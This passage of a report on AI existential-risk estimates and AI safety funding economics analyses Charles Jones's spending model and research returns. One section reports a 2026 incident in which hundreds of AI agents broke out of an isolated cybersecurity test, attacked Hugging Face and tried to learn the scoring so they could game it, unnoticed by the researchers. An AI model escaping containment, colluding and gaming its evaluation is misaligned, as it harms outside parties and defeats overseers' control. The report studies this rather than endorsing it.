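How precise an estimate must be depends on the decision. In a comment on AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter, a risk analyst argued that people care about p(doom) only when making particular choices, and should start by finding the threshold for each one. A funder who would act on any risk above 0.1 percent does not need to settle whether the risk is 5 or 20 percent. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) accepts that experts' guesses may be the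 best evidence available but recommends methods that do not force them into a single probability.

### What the 2026 incidents add

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of an isolated cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two safety research organisations, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania's summary of their investigation, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack. They were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could game it. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article adds that the researchers running the test did not know about the attack at the time and that other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

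These incidents are evidence against the belief that developers will notice and stop dangerous behaviour during testing, which is one reason for giving a low probability. They also show that large numbers of agents can work together on something nobody authorised. But to cause a catastrophe, AI systems would have to do permanent harm and overcome human efforts to stop them. The agents were pursuing a test result, and people discovered the attack and investigated it afterwards.

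The incidents should change an estimate more if they would be surprising in a world where AI was not on course to cause a catastrophe. A starting probability of 5 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 19. If such incidents are twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, the odds become 2 to 19 and the probability rises to 9.5 percent. If they are equally likely in both, the probability stays at 5 percent.

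The true ratio is probably only slightly above one, because many people who gave low estimates already expected this kind of behaviour. In the 2023 survey, 82 percent of researchers thought it likely that some leading AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Taking actions to gain power was the only one of 11 traits that the median respondent rated as less likely than not. The attack on Hugging Face is a clear example of a system finding an unexpected way to achieve its goals and weaker evidence of one acting to gain power, although it came 17 years before 2043.

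The public warnings that followed the incidents should carry less weight as separate evidence than the incidents themselves. According to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. If the incidents influenced such a judgement, counting both in full would count the same events twice. There is also no good survey from before and after the incidents. The website Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4 percent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The sample is small, and the result does not give a probability of extinction.

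### A low, a middle and a high value

Reasonable values for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 are 1, 5 and 20 percent. All three assume roughly the amount of safety work people already expect, because additional work can reduce only the risk that would otherwise remain.

The low value is the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, adjusted upward because their figure leaves out permanent disempowerment and predates the last four years of progress in AI. The middle value is the median of the 2023 survey, which is between the 3 percent from the tournament's AI experts and the 10 percent from the later survey. The high value is slightly above the mean of the later survey. Individual estimates of 50 or 70 percent are a poor basis for a general high value, because they come from a few self-selected people and Williams's estimate assumes that governments and companies do nothing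 to slow down.

The range does not cover every estimate. A reader who agrees with LeCun, or who expects AI to develop like a normal technology, may prefer a value far below 1 percent. That reader can scale the results down, because the benefit of removing a given share of the risk is proportional to the probability. At 0.1 percent, the benefit is a tenth of what it is at 1 percent.

Giving the three values equal weight produces an average of 8.7 percent, but more than three quarters of that comes from the high value. Using each value separately is more informative in any calculation of the right budget, such as the one by the economist Charles Jones. If a grant is worth making at 1 percent, the dispute over higher figures can't change the decision. If it is worth making only at 20 percent, the case for it depends on the minority of researchers whose very high answers pull the mean far above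 the median.

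## Calculating how much it would be worth spending

A government that has settled on a probability of catastrophe can use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to work out how much would be worth spending to reduce that risk. The best-known attempt is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). He found that spending at least 1 percent of US GDP a year could be worthwhile in most of the scenarios he considered, even for people who care only about those alive today. His estimate of what removing the risk would be worth is simple and hard to fault. But the model that turns this estimate into a budget appears to contain an error in its units, and nobody has measured how much risk a dollar removes, which matters most to the result.

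### The short version

When American agencies decide how safe to make a road or how clean to make the air, they use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount a government will spend to prevent one expected death. It is about $10 million. If 100 people each face a 1 percent risk of dying, one of them will die on average, so removing the risk is worth $10 million in total, or $100,000 per person.

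Jones applies the same reasoning to AI. A 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone gives each person a 1 percent chance of dying, so removing that risk is worth $100,000 per person. US GDP per head is about $86,000, according to Gilson's (2026) interview with Jones for Stanford's business school, so $100,000 is about 14 months' income. Spread over twenty years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or nearly 6 percent of GDP per head, which Jones rounds to 5 percent.

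This sum is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. A programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth at most $500 per person a year.

Jones supports the calculation with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people cut back activity to avoid a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of the population. If that was a reasonable price, a 1 percent risk from AI could justify spending at least as much. Jones does not claim that 4 percent was the right amount. However, an earlier model he built with two colleagues suggested that people would have paid 28 percent of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a death rate of 0.44 percent.

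The comparison with Covid is weaker than the calculation. Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on the paper, that people who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and that governments can give the vaccines they buy to their own citizens first. A country that prevents an AI catastrophe also protects everyone else, so its willingness to pay for Covid measures is a poor guide to what it would pay to prevent such a catastrophe.

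### The model

Jones's model describes an average person who divides income between consumption and mitigation, meaning anything that lowers the risk. After *T* years AI either kills everyone or does not, and if it does not, people live out the rest of their lives. The person chooses the mitigation spending *x* that makes this sum as large as possible:

u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*

Here *c* is consumption, u(*c*) is the wellbeing it brings, and δ(*x*) is the probability of extinction after spending *x*. *V* is the value of the life that remains once the danger has passed, and β reduces that value slightly because it lies in the future. Spending is at its best level when

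u′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β*V*.

The left side is the wellbeing lost when consumption falls by one more dollar. The right side is the gain from the improved chance of survival which that dollar buys. Jones rearranges the condition into a form that is easier to use:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = elasticity × remaining risk × value of life

In this equation, *s* is the share of income spent on mitigation, and the elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is expressed as a multiple of yearly consumption, which is $10 million divided by $56,000, or about 180. With an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent. Jones considers an elasticity of at least 0.01 plausible but gives no evidence for it.

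A full solution also needs a function that links spending to risk. Jones assumes that part of the risk would remain however much people spent, and that each additional year's worth of GDP removes the same proportion of whatever removable risk is left. In a slightly simplified notation,

risk after spending = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(*Ts*)].

The exponent *Ts* is total spending measured in years of GDP, because society spends the share *s* in each of *T* years.

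| Symbol | Meaning | Main case | Range in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Probability of extinction without mitigation | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| φ | Share of that risk that unlimited spending could remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| ξ | Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| *V* | Value of remaining life today, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| *T* | Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |
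| θ | Rate at which additional consumption loses value as people get richer | 2 | Fixed |
| β | Weight on the future | 0.99 for each year | Fixed |
| *W* | Value of future generations | 0 | Fixed at 0 |

In the main case in Jones's slides from August 2025, spending an entire year's GDP would lower the probability of extinction from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. The recommended spending is very large even under this pessimistic assumption about what money can do.

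### What the model recommends

In his main case, Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. The table gives his results when one assumption changes at a time. In the last three rows, the best policy is to spend nothing.

| Scenario | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains | Share of removable risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% | 67% |
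| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | 44% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | 80% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% | 33% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% | 76% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% | 15% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% | 87% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% | 44% |
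| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% | 75% |
| The danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% | 44% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% | 76% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% | 87% |
| Initial risk of 0.1% | 0 | 0.10% | 0 |
| Only 10% of the risk is removable | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 10% of the removable risk | 0 | 1% | 0 |

The best share of GDP to spend rises and then falls as spending becomes more effective. If spending a full year's GDP would remove 20 percent of the removable risk, society should spend 7.2 percent of GDP. The best share rises to 15.8 percent if a year's GDP would remove 50 percent, then falls to 12.5 percent if it would remove 80 percent, because society can buy most of the available safety for less. The best share also changes sharply when little of the risk is removable. Society should spend 5.9 percent of GDP if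 20 percent of the risk is removable, but nothing if 10 percent is.

Jones's rule of thumb multiplies the value of removing all the removable risk, in years of GDP, by ξ and by *T*. If the result is below 1, even the first dollar is not worth spending. In the main case, the result is 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3. If the work were five times less effective, the result would fall to 0.6 and the best budget would be zero.

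Since the right assumptions are unknown, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from the ranges above. He repeated this with one future generation included, and with an initial risk of up to 10 percent.

| Simulation | Average best spending | Runs in which the best spending is zero | Runs in which it is at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present generation only, risk of 0 to 2% | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
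| One future generation counts | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Present generation only, risk of 0 to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

The proportions of runs depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they are not probabilities that spending is worthwhile. He had no data on which to base the range for effectiveness. He treats it as equally likely that spending a year's GDP would remove 5 percent of the removable risk and that it would remove 95 percent.

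The version with future generations adds only one generation, the same size as the present one, and gives each newborn twice the value of a 40-year-old's remaining life, which triples what is at stake. The case for spending doesn't depend on putting any such value on people who do not yet exist, which some critics reject. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley likewise conclude that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general.

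### The main case by hand

A reader can check the main case with a calculator. The average American in the model is 40 and has 40 years to live. When the danger arrives ten years later 30 years remain, so the value of life falls from 180 to 135 years of consumption. Discounting it by 1 percent a year for ten years leaves 122. Half of the 1 percent risk is removable, so removing all of that half is worth 0.5 percent of 122, or about 0.6 of a year's GDP. (The model treats GDP and consumption as the same thing.)

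Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP. Each year of GDP spent halves the removable risk, so about a third of that risk is left (0.5 to the power of 1.58 is 0.33). The total risk falls from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, as Jones reports. But a reduction of 0.33 percentage points is worth 0.33 percent of 122 years of GDP, or 0.4 years. Society would spend nearly four times what that reduction is worth, and more than twice what eliminating all the removable risk would be worth.

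The dollar figures lead to the same conclusion. Spending a year's GDP would cost each person $86,000 and lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $25,000 to each person.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, but the model subtracts ten years of mitigation spending as if it were a single year's. The rule of thumb has the same error, because it multiplies by *T*. Without that multiplication, the main case scores 0.3 instead of 3, and the best amount to spend is zero.

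Counting all ten years of cost has the same effect on the model as dividing the risk by ten, so the corrected answer for a 5 percent risk is the one Jones reports for 0.5 percent. The next table applies this correction to the low, middle and high probabilities chosen earlier. It relies on the strong assumption that all the risk falls within the next ten years and that every other value stays the same as in the main case.

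| Probability of extinction | Best spending, model as published | Best spending, all ten years of cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP | 0 |
| 5% | 32.6% of GDP | 8.3% of GDP |
| 20% | 46.2% of GDP | 23.2% of GDP |

With the correction, the first dollar is worth spending only if the risk is above about 2.4 percent. Below that, the best amount to spend depends on whether future people count. At a risk of 1 percent, including one future generation raises it from zero to about 2.7 percent of GDP. The correction also divides the stakes by between 5 and 20 in every run of the simulation, so the best amount would be zero in far more than a third of the runs.

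The figures above come from the March 2025 version of Jones's paper and match those in the January 2025 draft. In January 2026, Jones was still giving Gilson an average of just over 8 percent of GDP and a minimum of 1 percent, or more than $310 billion a year. His wording did become more cautious after the draft, which called it "optimal" to invest at least 1 percent of GDP in most scenarios. The March version and the published chapter say only that such spending "can be justified". The March introduction also warns that willingness to pay must be multiplied by the effectiveness of the spending, a warning the draft gave in its conclusion.

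### How much risk a dollar removes

The correction lowers the recommended budget but does not show that current spending is too high. Both the published and corrected results depend on an assumed link between spending and risk. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, Jones (2025) called the effect of another billion dollars "a tricky question".

The shape of the link between spending and risk matters as much as its strength. In Jones's function, the first dollar is only about 1.4 times as effective as the average dollar when spending reaches a full year's GDP. That is an odd assumption for a field that spends a tiny fraction of GDP, because the best and cheapest projects usually come first. With US GDP at $31 trillion, the main case implies that the first $1 billion lowers the probability of extinction by about one in nine million. In a population of 340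 million, that saves 38 American lives in expectation, at $26 million each, which is more than an agency would pay per life saved by making a road safer.

Suppose instead that $1 billion removes one thousandth of a 1 percent risk. The spending would then save an expected 3,400 American lives at about $300,000 each, and would be one of the best purchases a government could make. The two assumptions differ by a factor of about 90, and no experiment or historical record shows which is closer to the truth.

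Jones's shorter equation shows how much the shape of the function matters. It can be solved by assuming that the elasticity stays at 0.01 however much society spends, so that every doubling of the budget lowers the risk by about 0.7 percent of its current level. After the same correction for ten years of cost, the optimal spending falls from 1.8 percent to 0.18 percent of GDP, or about $56 billion a year. Both calculations assume a 1 percent risk and count only present Americans, but the optimum is zero with one function and many times what the world spends now with the other.

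A wide range of estimates for effectiveness doesn't justify choosing the middle one. In a talk discussing the paper, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York raised two alternatives to Jones's approach. A government that dislikes uncertainty could plan for the worst plausible probability, which would favour spending more. A government could also revise its budget as it learns more about the danger. Revising the budget fits the problem better than spending a fixed share of GDP for ten years, because early spending can reveal how effective later spending would be.

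### An optimum for a whole society

Even a correct version of the model would give the best level of spending for an entire country over many years, not a budget for the organisations that now work on AI safety, which could not use anything like $310 billion next year. Lashkari put total US investment in AI at about 1 percent of GDP and spending on climate change at 0.6 to 1.2 percent. A 1 percent budget for mitigating AI risk would therefore be about as large as either.

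In the discussion after his talk, Jones asked what $100 billion could buy and said he did not know. He suggested taxing the chips that companies use to train AI and spending the revenue on safety research. He had in mind a tax of ten times the price of a chip, which would slow AI development as well as raise money.

Much of the mitigation in the model may therefore be growth that society gives up rather than research it pays for. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *I think we will be ok* that sharply slowing AI progress is the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI, and that this will not happen because AI is too valuable. Others would dispute that research can do nothing, but a slowdown could easily cost as much as Jones's whole budget. If advanced AI would raise growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, a one-year delay would leave income about 7 percent lower in every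 later year than without the delay. That loss, none of which would fund research, is close to the 8 percent average in the simulation.

The model can't be used to judge whether such a delay is worthwhile, because it takes income as given. Lashkari doubted that mitigation can be separated from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk also affect development. Models that do weigh growth against extinction produce very different results depending on how quickly additional consumption loses its value. *The Economics of p(doom)* considers a government that discounts the future by 3 percent a year and expects AI to raise growth to 30 percent. If additional consumption loses value slowly (θ = 1), the government would accept a 45 percent risk of immediate extinction in return for that growth. If it loses value faster (θ = 1.5), the government would accept only a 0.28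 percent risk (according to the paper's table of results; the accompanying text misplaces the decimal point). Slowing down therefore looks clearly worthwhile if θ is 1.5, but not if it is 1.

The model also doesn't specify who would pay. Chevalier accepts that society should invest much more against AI risk, but doubts that governments will do so. She uses asteroids as a test case, because a large one could also kill people everywhere. She generously puts American spending on asteroid defence at $3 billion and guesses that it halved the risk, lowering the chance that an asteroid wipes out the US population within ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That would save about 4,000 lives in expectation, at roughly $750,000 each. Jones's calculation uses a value ten times higher, $7.5 million, for a life ten years from now.

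Chevalier's figure depends on her guess about how far the risk fell, and it describes what governments do, which may be a mistake. Most Americans support asteroid defence, so low spending on it does not prove that they put little value on preventing extinction. They may find small probabilities hard to judge. Ord suggests that countries may also be waiting for one another to act. Governments outside the United States and Europe spend almost nothing on asteroid defence. The temptation to wait is stronger with AI, because a country that leaves safety to others can profit from faster development.

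### The claim of a thousandfold shortfall

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a pseudonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Jones's results to estimate how underfunded the AI safety field is. The "3 OOMs" in the title are three orders of magnitude, or a factor of a thousand. The post puts the right level of US spending at 1 to 8 percent of GDP, or $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. It divides this by global AI safety spending in 2024, just over $100 million, and concludes that spending is too low by a factor of 3,000 to 15,000.

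Parts of the arithmetic are wrong or out of date. Eight percent of GDP would be about $2.3 trillion, and $1.5 trillion is closer to 5 percent. The figure for current spending was too low even for 2024, when Coefficient Giving alone committed more than that. Coefficient Giving expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026, and dividing $290 billion by that $1 billion gives a shortfall of 290 times. Jones compared $100 billion a year with a guess of "maybe a billion dollars" for all current spending, including by companies, and concluded that the world probably invests 100 times too little.

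The weakest step is using 1 to 8 percent of GDP as the amount the field should receive. This presents an assumption about effectiveness as a finding, counts slowdowns and taxes that are not part of the field's budget, and repeats the error in the units. When the units are corrected, the best budget in the same main case is zero, and no ratio of the right budget to the current one would mean much. A commenter on the post who had not read the paper noticed part of the problem and asked how much risk reduction Jones assumed for each dollar. The commenter also feared that spending $100 billion a year could leave the world worse off than spending nothing, since people in the field already accuse one another of increasing the risk.

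Another commenter objected that charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes, save a life for about $5,000, or 2,000 times less than the $10 million in the calculation. The commenter confuses the most it is worth paying to save a life with what saving one costs. If $1 billion removed one thousandth of a 1 percent risk to 8 billion people, it would save 80,000 expected lives at $12,500 each, which is 2.5 times GiveWell's figure rather than 2,000 times. The author replied that Jones's argument is meant for governments that already use the $10 million figure. That is fair, but it does not help a donor who can give to either cause.

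The value of a statistical life is more useful for finding a threshold than for calculating an ideal budget. Suppose the United States spent an additional $10 billion on AI safety over ten years, or $1 billion a year. At $10 million a life, removing a 1 percent risk of death for 340 million Americans is worth $34 trillion. The additional spending would therefore pay for itself if it removed one part in 3,400 of that risk, even without counting anyone abroad or in the future. The threshold falls to one part in 17,000 if the risk is 5 percent, and to one part in 68,000 if it is 20 percent. These thresholds are low, and a government that thinks the field would meet them has a good reason to spend more, whatever the ideal share of GDP may be.

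## Estimating what the next dollar or researcher adds

At a 1 percent risk, an additional $10 billion over ten years would pay for itself if it removed one part in 3,400 of that risk. Whether it would do so depends on what the additional money would achieve, not on what the field has achieved so far. Suppose AI safety work has already removed a tenth of the risk for $3 billion. That money was very well spent, but if the good projects are finished and another $1 billion would remove no more risk, a funder should give nothing. If the first $3 billion had instead removed no risk but had brought a useful method within reach, the next $1 billion could still be the best grant available.

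Nobody can measure the marginal return directly, so a funder has to assume a curve linking spending to benefit and then look for evidence about its shape.

### Logarithmic returns

The most common assumption is that returns are logarithmic. If a field spends *x*, then

benefit = *k* × ln(*x*),

where ln is the natural logarithm and *k* measures how productive the field is. Doubling the spending adds *k* × ln(2*x*) − *k* × ln(*x*) = *k* × ln(2), or about 0.69*k*, whatever *x* was. The value of the next dollar is the slope of the curve:

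value of the next dollar = *k* / *x*.

A field that doubles in size therefore gets half as much from its next dollar. If each doubling removes 1 percent of the risk, *k* is 1.44 percent. Another $5 million then removes about 0.014 percent of the risk when the field spends $500 million, and 0.007 percent when it spends $1 billion.

Each doubling also costs twice as much as the one before. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion a year costs an extra $10 billion over ten years, and to be worth that it has to remove one part in 3,400 of a 1 percent risk. Going from $8 billion to $16 billion costs an extra $80 billion over the same period, so it has to remove one part in 425.

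The formula can only describe a middle range of spending. At zero spending it gives a benefit of minus infinity, and at some very high level it gives a risk reduction of more than 100%.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the best-known argument for this curve in a series of posts that includes *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He starts with a single problem that researchers will solve once they have spent a certain amount on it. Nobody knows that amount, even to within a factor of ten. As a rough test of this uncertainty, he suggests that no range from *X* to 10*X* should have more than a 30 percent chance of containing the amount.

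Someone this uncertain has little reason to prefer one doubling to another, so each gets the same probability. If *a* is the lowest plausible cost and *b* the highest, the chance that a total of *z* is enough is

ln(*z*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*).

For a problem that might cost anything from $10 million to $100 billion to solve, each doubling of spending adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. Researchers who have spent $1 billion without success can rule out lower costs, and their next $100 million has about a 2 percent chance of solving the problem. After $10 billion without success, that chance is 0.4 percent.

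Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to a whole field of problems. Suppose that ten problems cost $10 million each to solve, ten cost $100 million each and ten cost $1 billion each, and that all the solutions are equally useful. Researchers who start with the cheapest problems get ten solutions for $100 million, ten more for another $1 billion and the last ten for another $10 billion. Each batch brings the same benefit but costs ten times as much as the one before, so the total benefit grows roughly with the logarithm of spending.

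The result does not depend on sorting problems this neatly, which real researchers can't do. Returns are also roughly logarithmic if researchers know everything and start with the problems that offer the most benefit for their cost. If they know nothing and work on all the problems at once, returns fall a little more slowly. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, with 100 problems that are each 5 percent harder than the last, doubling the effort from 1,000 units to 2,000 lowers the marginal return by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 for logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9.

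The argument assumes that problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, that easy problems are no more valuable than hard ones, and that no single discovery outweighs all the others. The last assumption may be wrong for AI safety. If one reliable method of giving AI systems safe goals would remove most of the danger, the field's work is more like solving a single large problem. Logarithmic returns would then describe the chance of solving it, and progress would come in one jump or not at all.

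### Growth from $500 million to $1.5 billion

Suppose a field spends $500 million a year, its next dollar does $10 worth of good, and its budget then triples. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar now does a third as much good, or about $3.33 worth.

The curve is steeper if the easiest projects are also the most valuable, and Cotton-Barratt accepts that they sometimes are. On the table's steeper curve, the value of the next dollar is proportional to 1/*x*², so tripling the budget divides that value by nine.

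An S-shaped curve has increasing returns at first and diminishing returns later. Cotton-Barratt describes one way this could happen. If a problem has an uncertain part and a large part of known cost, spending less than the known cost cannot solve it. In AI safety, a company might need good tests, monitoring and security before it could trust a powerful system, so funding any one of them would achieve little until the others were ready. The S-shaped rows use the formula *x*²/(*x*² + *h*²), where *h* is the budget that produces half of the field's maximum possible benefit.

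| Curve | Next dollar at $500 million | Next dollar at $1.5 billion | Average over the added $1 billion | Budget at which the next dollar falls to $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | $10 | $3.33 | $5.49 | $1 billion |
| Steeper than logarithmic | $10 | $1.11 | $3.33 | $0.7 billion |
| S-shaped, *h* = $3 billion | $10 | $20.28 | $16.44 | $6 billion |
| S-shaped, *h* = $1 billion | $10 | $4.44 | $7.69 | $1.4 billion |

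In every row, the next dollar still does more than a dollar's worth of good when spending is at $1.5 billion, so a government that could raise the money should keep spending. A donor whose best alternative does $5 of good per dollar should stop at $0.7 billion on the steeper curve and continue to $6 billion on one of the S-shaped ones. The two S-shaped rows show that increasing returns in the past are no reason to expect them now. With *h* at $1 billion, the curve is steepest at about $580 million, so most of the growth happens after returns have begun to fall.

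In Cotton-Barratt's model, the value of another dollar depends on the total ever spent, whereas the example, like most discussions of AI safety funding, uses this year's budget. If a field has spent $3 billion so far, tripling next year's budget from $500 million to $1.5 billion brings the total to $4.5 billion instead of $3.5 billion. On a logarithmic curve, that makes the last dollar of the year worth 22 percent less than it would have been, compared with 67 percent less if only the annual budget counted. The reduction approaches two thirds only if the larger budget continues for many years. A single year of rapid growth therefore uses up fewer of the good projects than the table suggests, although it may cause crowding.

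The estimate also depends on whose spending counts. If companies and governments already spent another $5 billion on work that served the same purpose, an extra $1 billion would lower the value of the next dollar by only 15 percent, but that dollar would have been worth much less to begin with. In the online discussion *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected?* (Rockwell 2023), Carl Shulman argued that people who focus on catastrophic risks do kinds of work that nobody else attempts, and that this work has its own diminishing returns. If he is right, it is better to use the smaller total, which excludes the company and government spending.

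Another participant, Linch, used the method from the climate comparison to compare AI safety with the prevention of biological catastrophes, which received roughly $1 billion a year. If doubling the AI safety budget is ten times as valuable as doubling the biological one, an additional person does equal good in either field once AI safety spends $10 billion a year.

### The record of other research fields

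Several established fields show a pattern that fits logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries came at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States have followed a similar pattern. If every doubling of resources brings the same benefit, and resources double at regular intervals, progress will be steady.

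The most thorough evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (Charles Jones also built the budget model). They measured research productivity in each field by dividing its progress by the effective number of researchers, which they calculated as research spending divided by the wage of a highly educated worker. They found that doubling chip density every two years took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

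| Field and measure | Period | Average yearly change in research productivity | Years for it to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 |
| Density of computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 |
| Heart disease, years of life saved per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | −7.2% | 10 |
| Breast cancer, years of life saved per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | −10.1% | 7 |
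| All cancers, years of life saved per publication | 1975–2006 | −0.6% | 116 |

The finding has held up well. Bloom and colleagues kept the factor of 18 in the 2020 version, published in the *American Economic Review*. According to the blog Nintil, Boeing and Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States in a follow-up.

However, research productivity can fall a long way even when returns diminish slowly. Chips had one of the faster falls in the table, yet Bloom and colleagues calculate that chips had the mildest diminishing returns of the cases they could compare. Each doubling of chip density lowered research productivity by only about 13 percent, whereas a doubling of the whole economy's productivity would lower it by about 90 percent. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because companies hired so many researchers and made so much progress.

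The result also depends on the unit of progress. Bloom and colleagues count a constant percentage improvement as a constant flow of ideas. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* doubts that this should be the benchmark. The output of each chip researcher has risen more than 100,000-fold since 1971 if it is counted in transistors added per chip instead of doublings. AI safety has no agreed unit of progress, so nobody can yet do the same calculation for it.

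Even where research productivity has clearly fallen, the reason may not be that ideas are harder to find. The essay *against the burden of knowledge* argues that scientific institutions may waste the extra money, or that good ideas may face growing barriers before anyone can use them. The reason matters little to a funder if AI safety has the same institutions and barriers, but it matters a lot if the field can avoid them.

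Most of the evidence comes from fields much older than AI safety, where spending was less than $2 million in 2014. When Bloom and colleagues could follow a field from an earlier stage, they sometimes found that research productivity rose. In cancer research, it rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then fell. A published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, and just over one by 2006. Cotton-Barratt also expects returns at the start of a field to be higher than the logarithmic curve predicts. He cites a paper by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of all contributors in new fields, and with the logarithm only in mature ones. If benefit followed a square root, tripling the field would leave the next dollar worth 58 percent of its earlier value, instead of the 33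 percent that the logarithmic curve predicts.

Fast growth can also cause crowding, when researchers duplicate one another's work or employers hire less able people. Bloom and colleagues' main results already allow for less able recruits, because their measure weights researchers by pay. The main results leave out duplication, but the authors also test a version in which the number of new ideas rises with the number of researchers to the power of 0.75. Tripling the staff would then produce 2.3 times as many ideas, not three times as many. They expect the effect to be stronger if research doubles within a year than if it grows gradually, though they say economists do not agree on its size. (Studies of very large scientific fields raise a separate worry, about whether new ideas still get attention.)

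The logarithmic curve is a reasonable starting point for AI safety, and possibly a pessimistic one because the field is young. But all of these curves assume that research productivity, *k*, stays the same as the field grows.

### Why returns may be rising

Unlike researchers who work on cancer or crops, AI safety researchers study something that changes every few months. Coefficient Giving wrote in October 2025 that it had been slow to act on the view that advances in AI capabilities were raising the returns to technical safety work, and was now catching up. It saw many more concrete opportunities than in the recent past. New models had given researchers better tools, including for checking software by mathematical proof, and progress in AI had drawn more qualified people to the field.

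Amodei (2026) similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that researchers can learn more from today's models than from earlier ones. He writes that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

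If they are right, *k* has risen, and the marginal return has fallen less than the growth of the field suggests. The value of the next dollar is *k*/*x*, so it stays the same if *k* grows as fast as spending. Coefficient Giving's commitments will have grown about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. If the whole field grew as fast, its research would have to be six times as productive as in 2024 for the next dollar to be worth as much. If *k* has only doubled, that dollar is worth a third as much.

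No one has measured the increase, and neither source is neutral. Coefficient Giving was seeking donors, and Amodei runs a company that sells the models he describes. But the claim is plausible, because researchers can now observe behaviour they could only predict before, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Coefficient Giving's admission that it acted too late is also a little more credible because it is awkward for a funder to make.

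Better tools can offset the exhaustion of easy ideas for a long time. The essay *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* argues that ideas do get harder to find, but that people also get better at finding them, and that over the long run this improvement has usually outweighed the added difficulty. The same tools speed up work on capabilities, however, so more productive safety research doesn't ensure that safety keeps pace.

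*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues for spending money sooner rather than saving it, other things being equal, because the danger may come early and money spent later will join a larger field in which each dollar adds less. Rising returns justify waiting only if a funder expects research productivity to grow faster than the field and is confident that the later work would still come in time.

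### Work that has to follow in order

Some research cannot go faster with more people. A team may have to train a model, study how it behaves, design a new method in response and then train another model to test it. Additional staff can run more experiments at each stage, but they can't begin the last stage before they have the results of the first.

In a hypothetical case, two research programmes would each take six years with the present staff, and dangerous AI systems are four years away. The programmes differ only in how much of the work people can divide among themselves.

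| | Mostly shareable work | Mostly sequential work |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that must follow one another | 1.5 years | 4.5 years |
| Work that more people can share | 4.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Total time with present staff | 6 years | 6 years |
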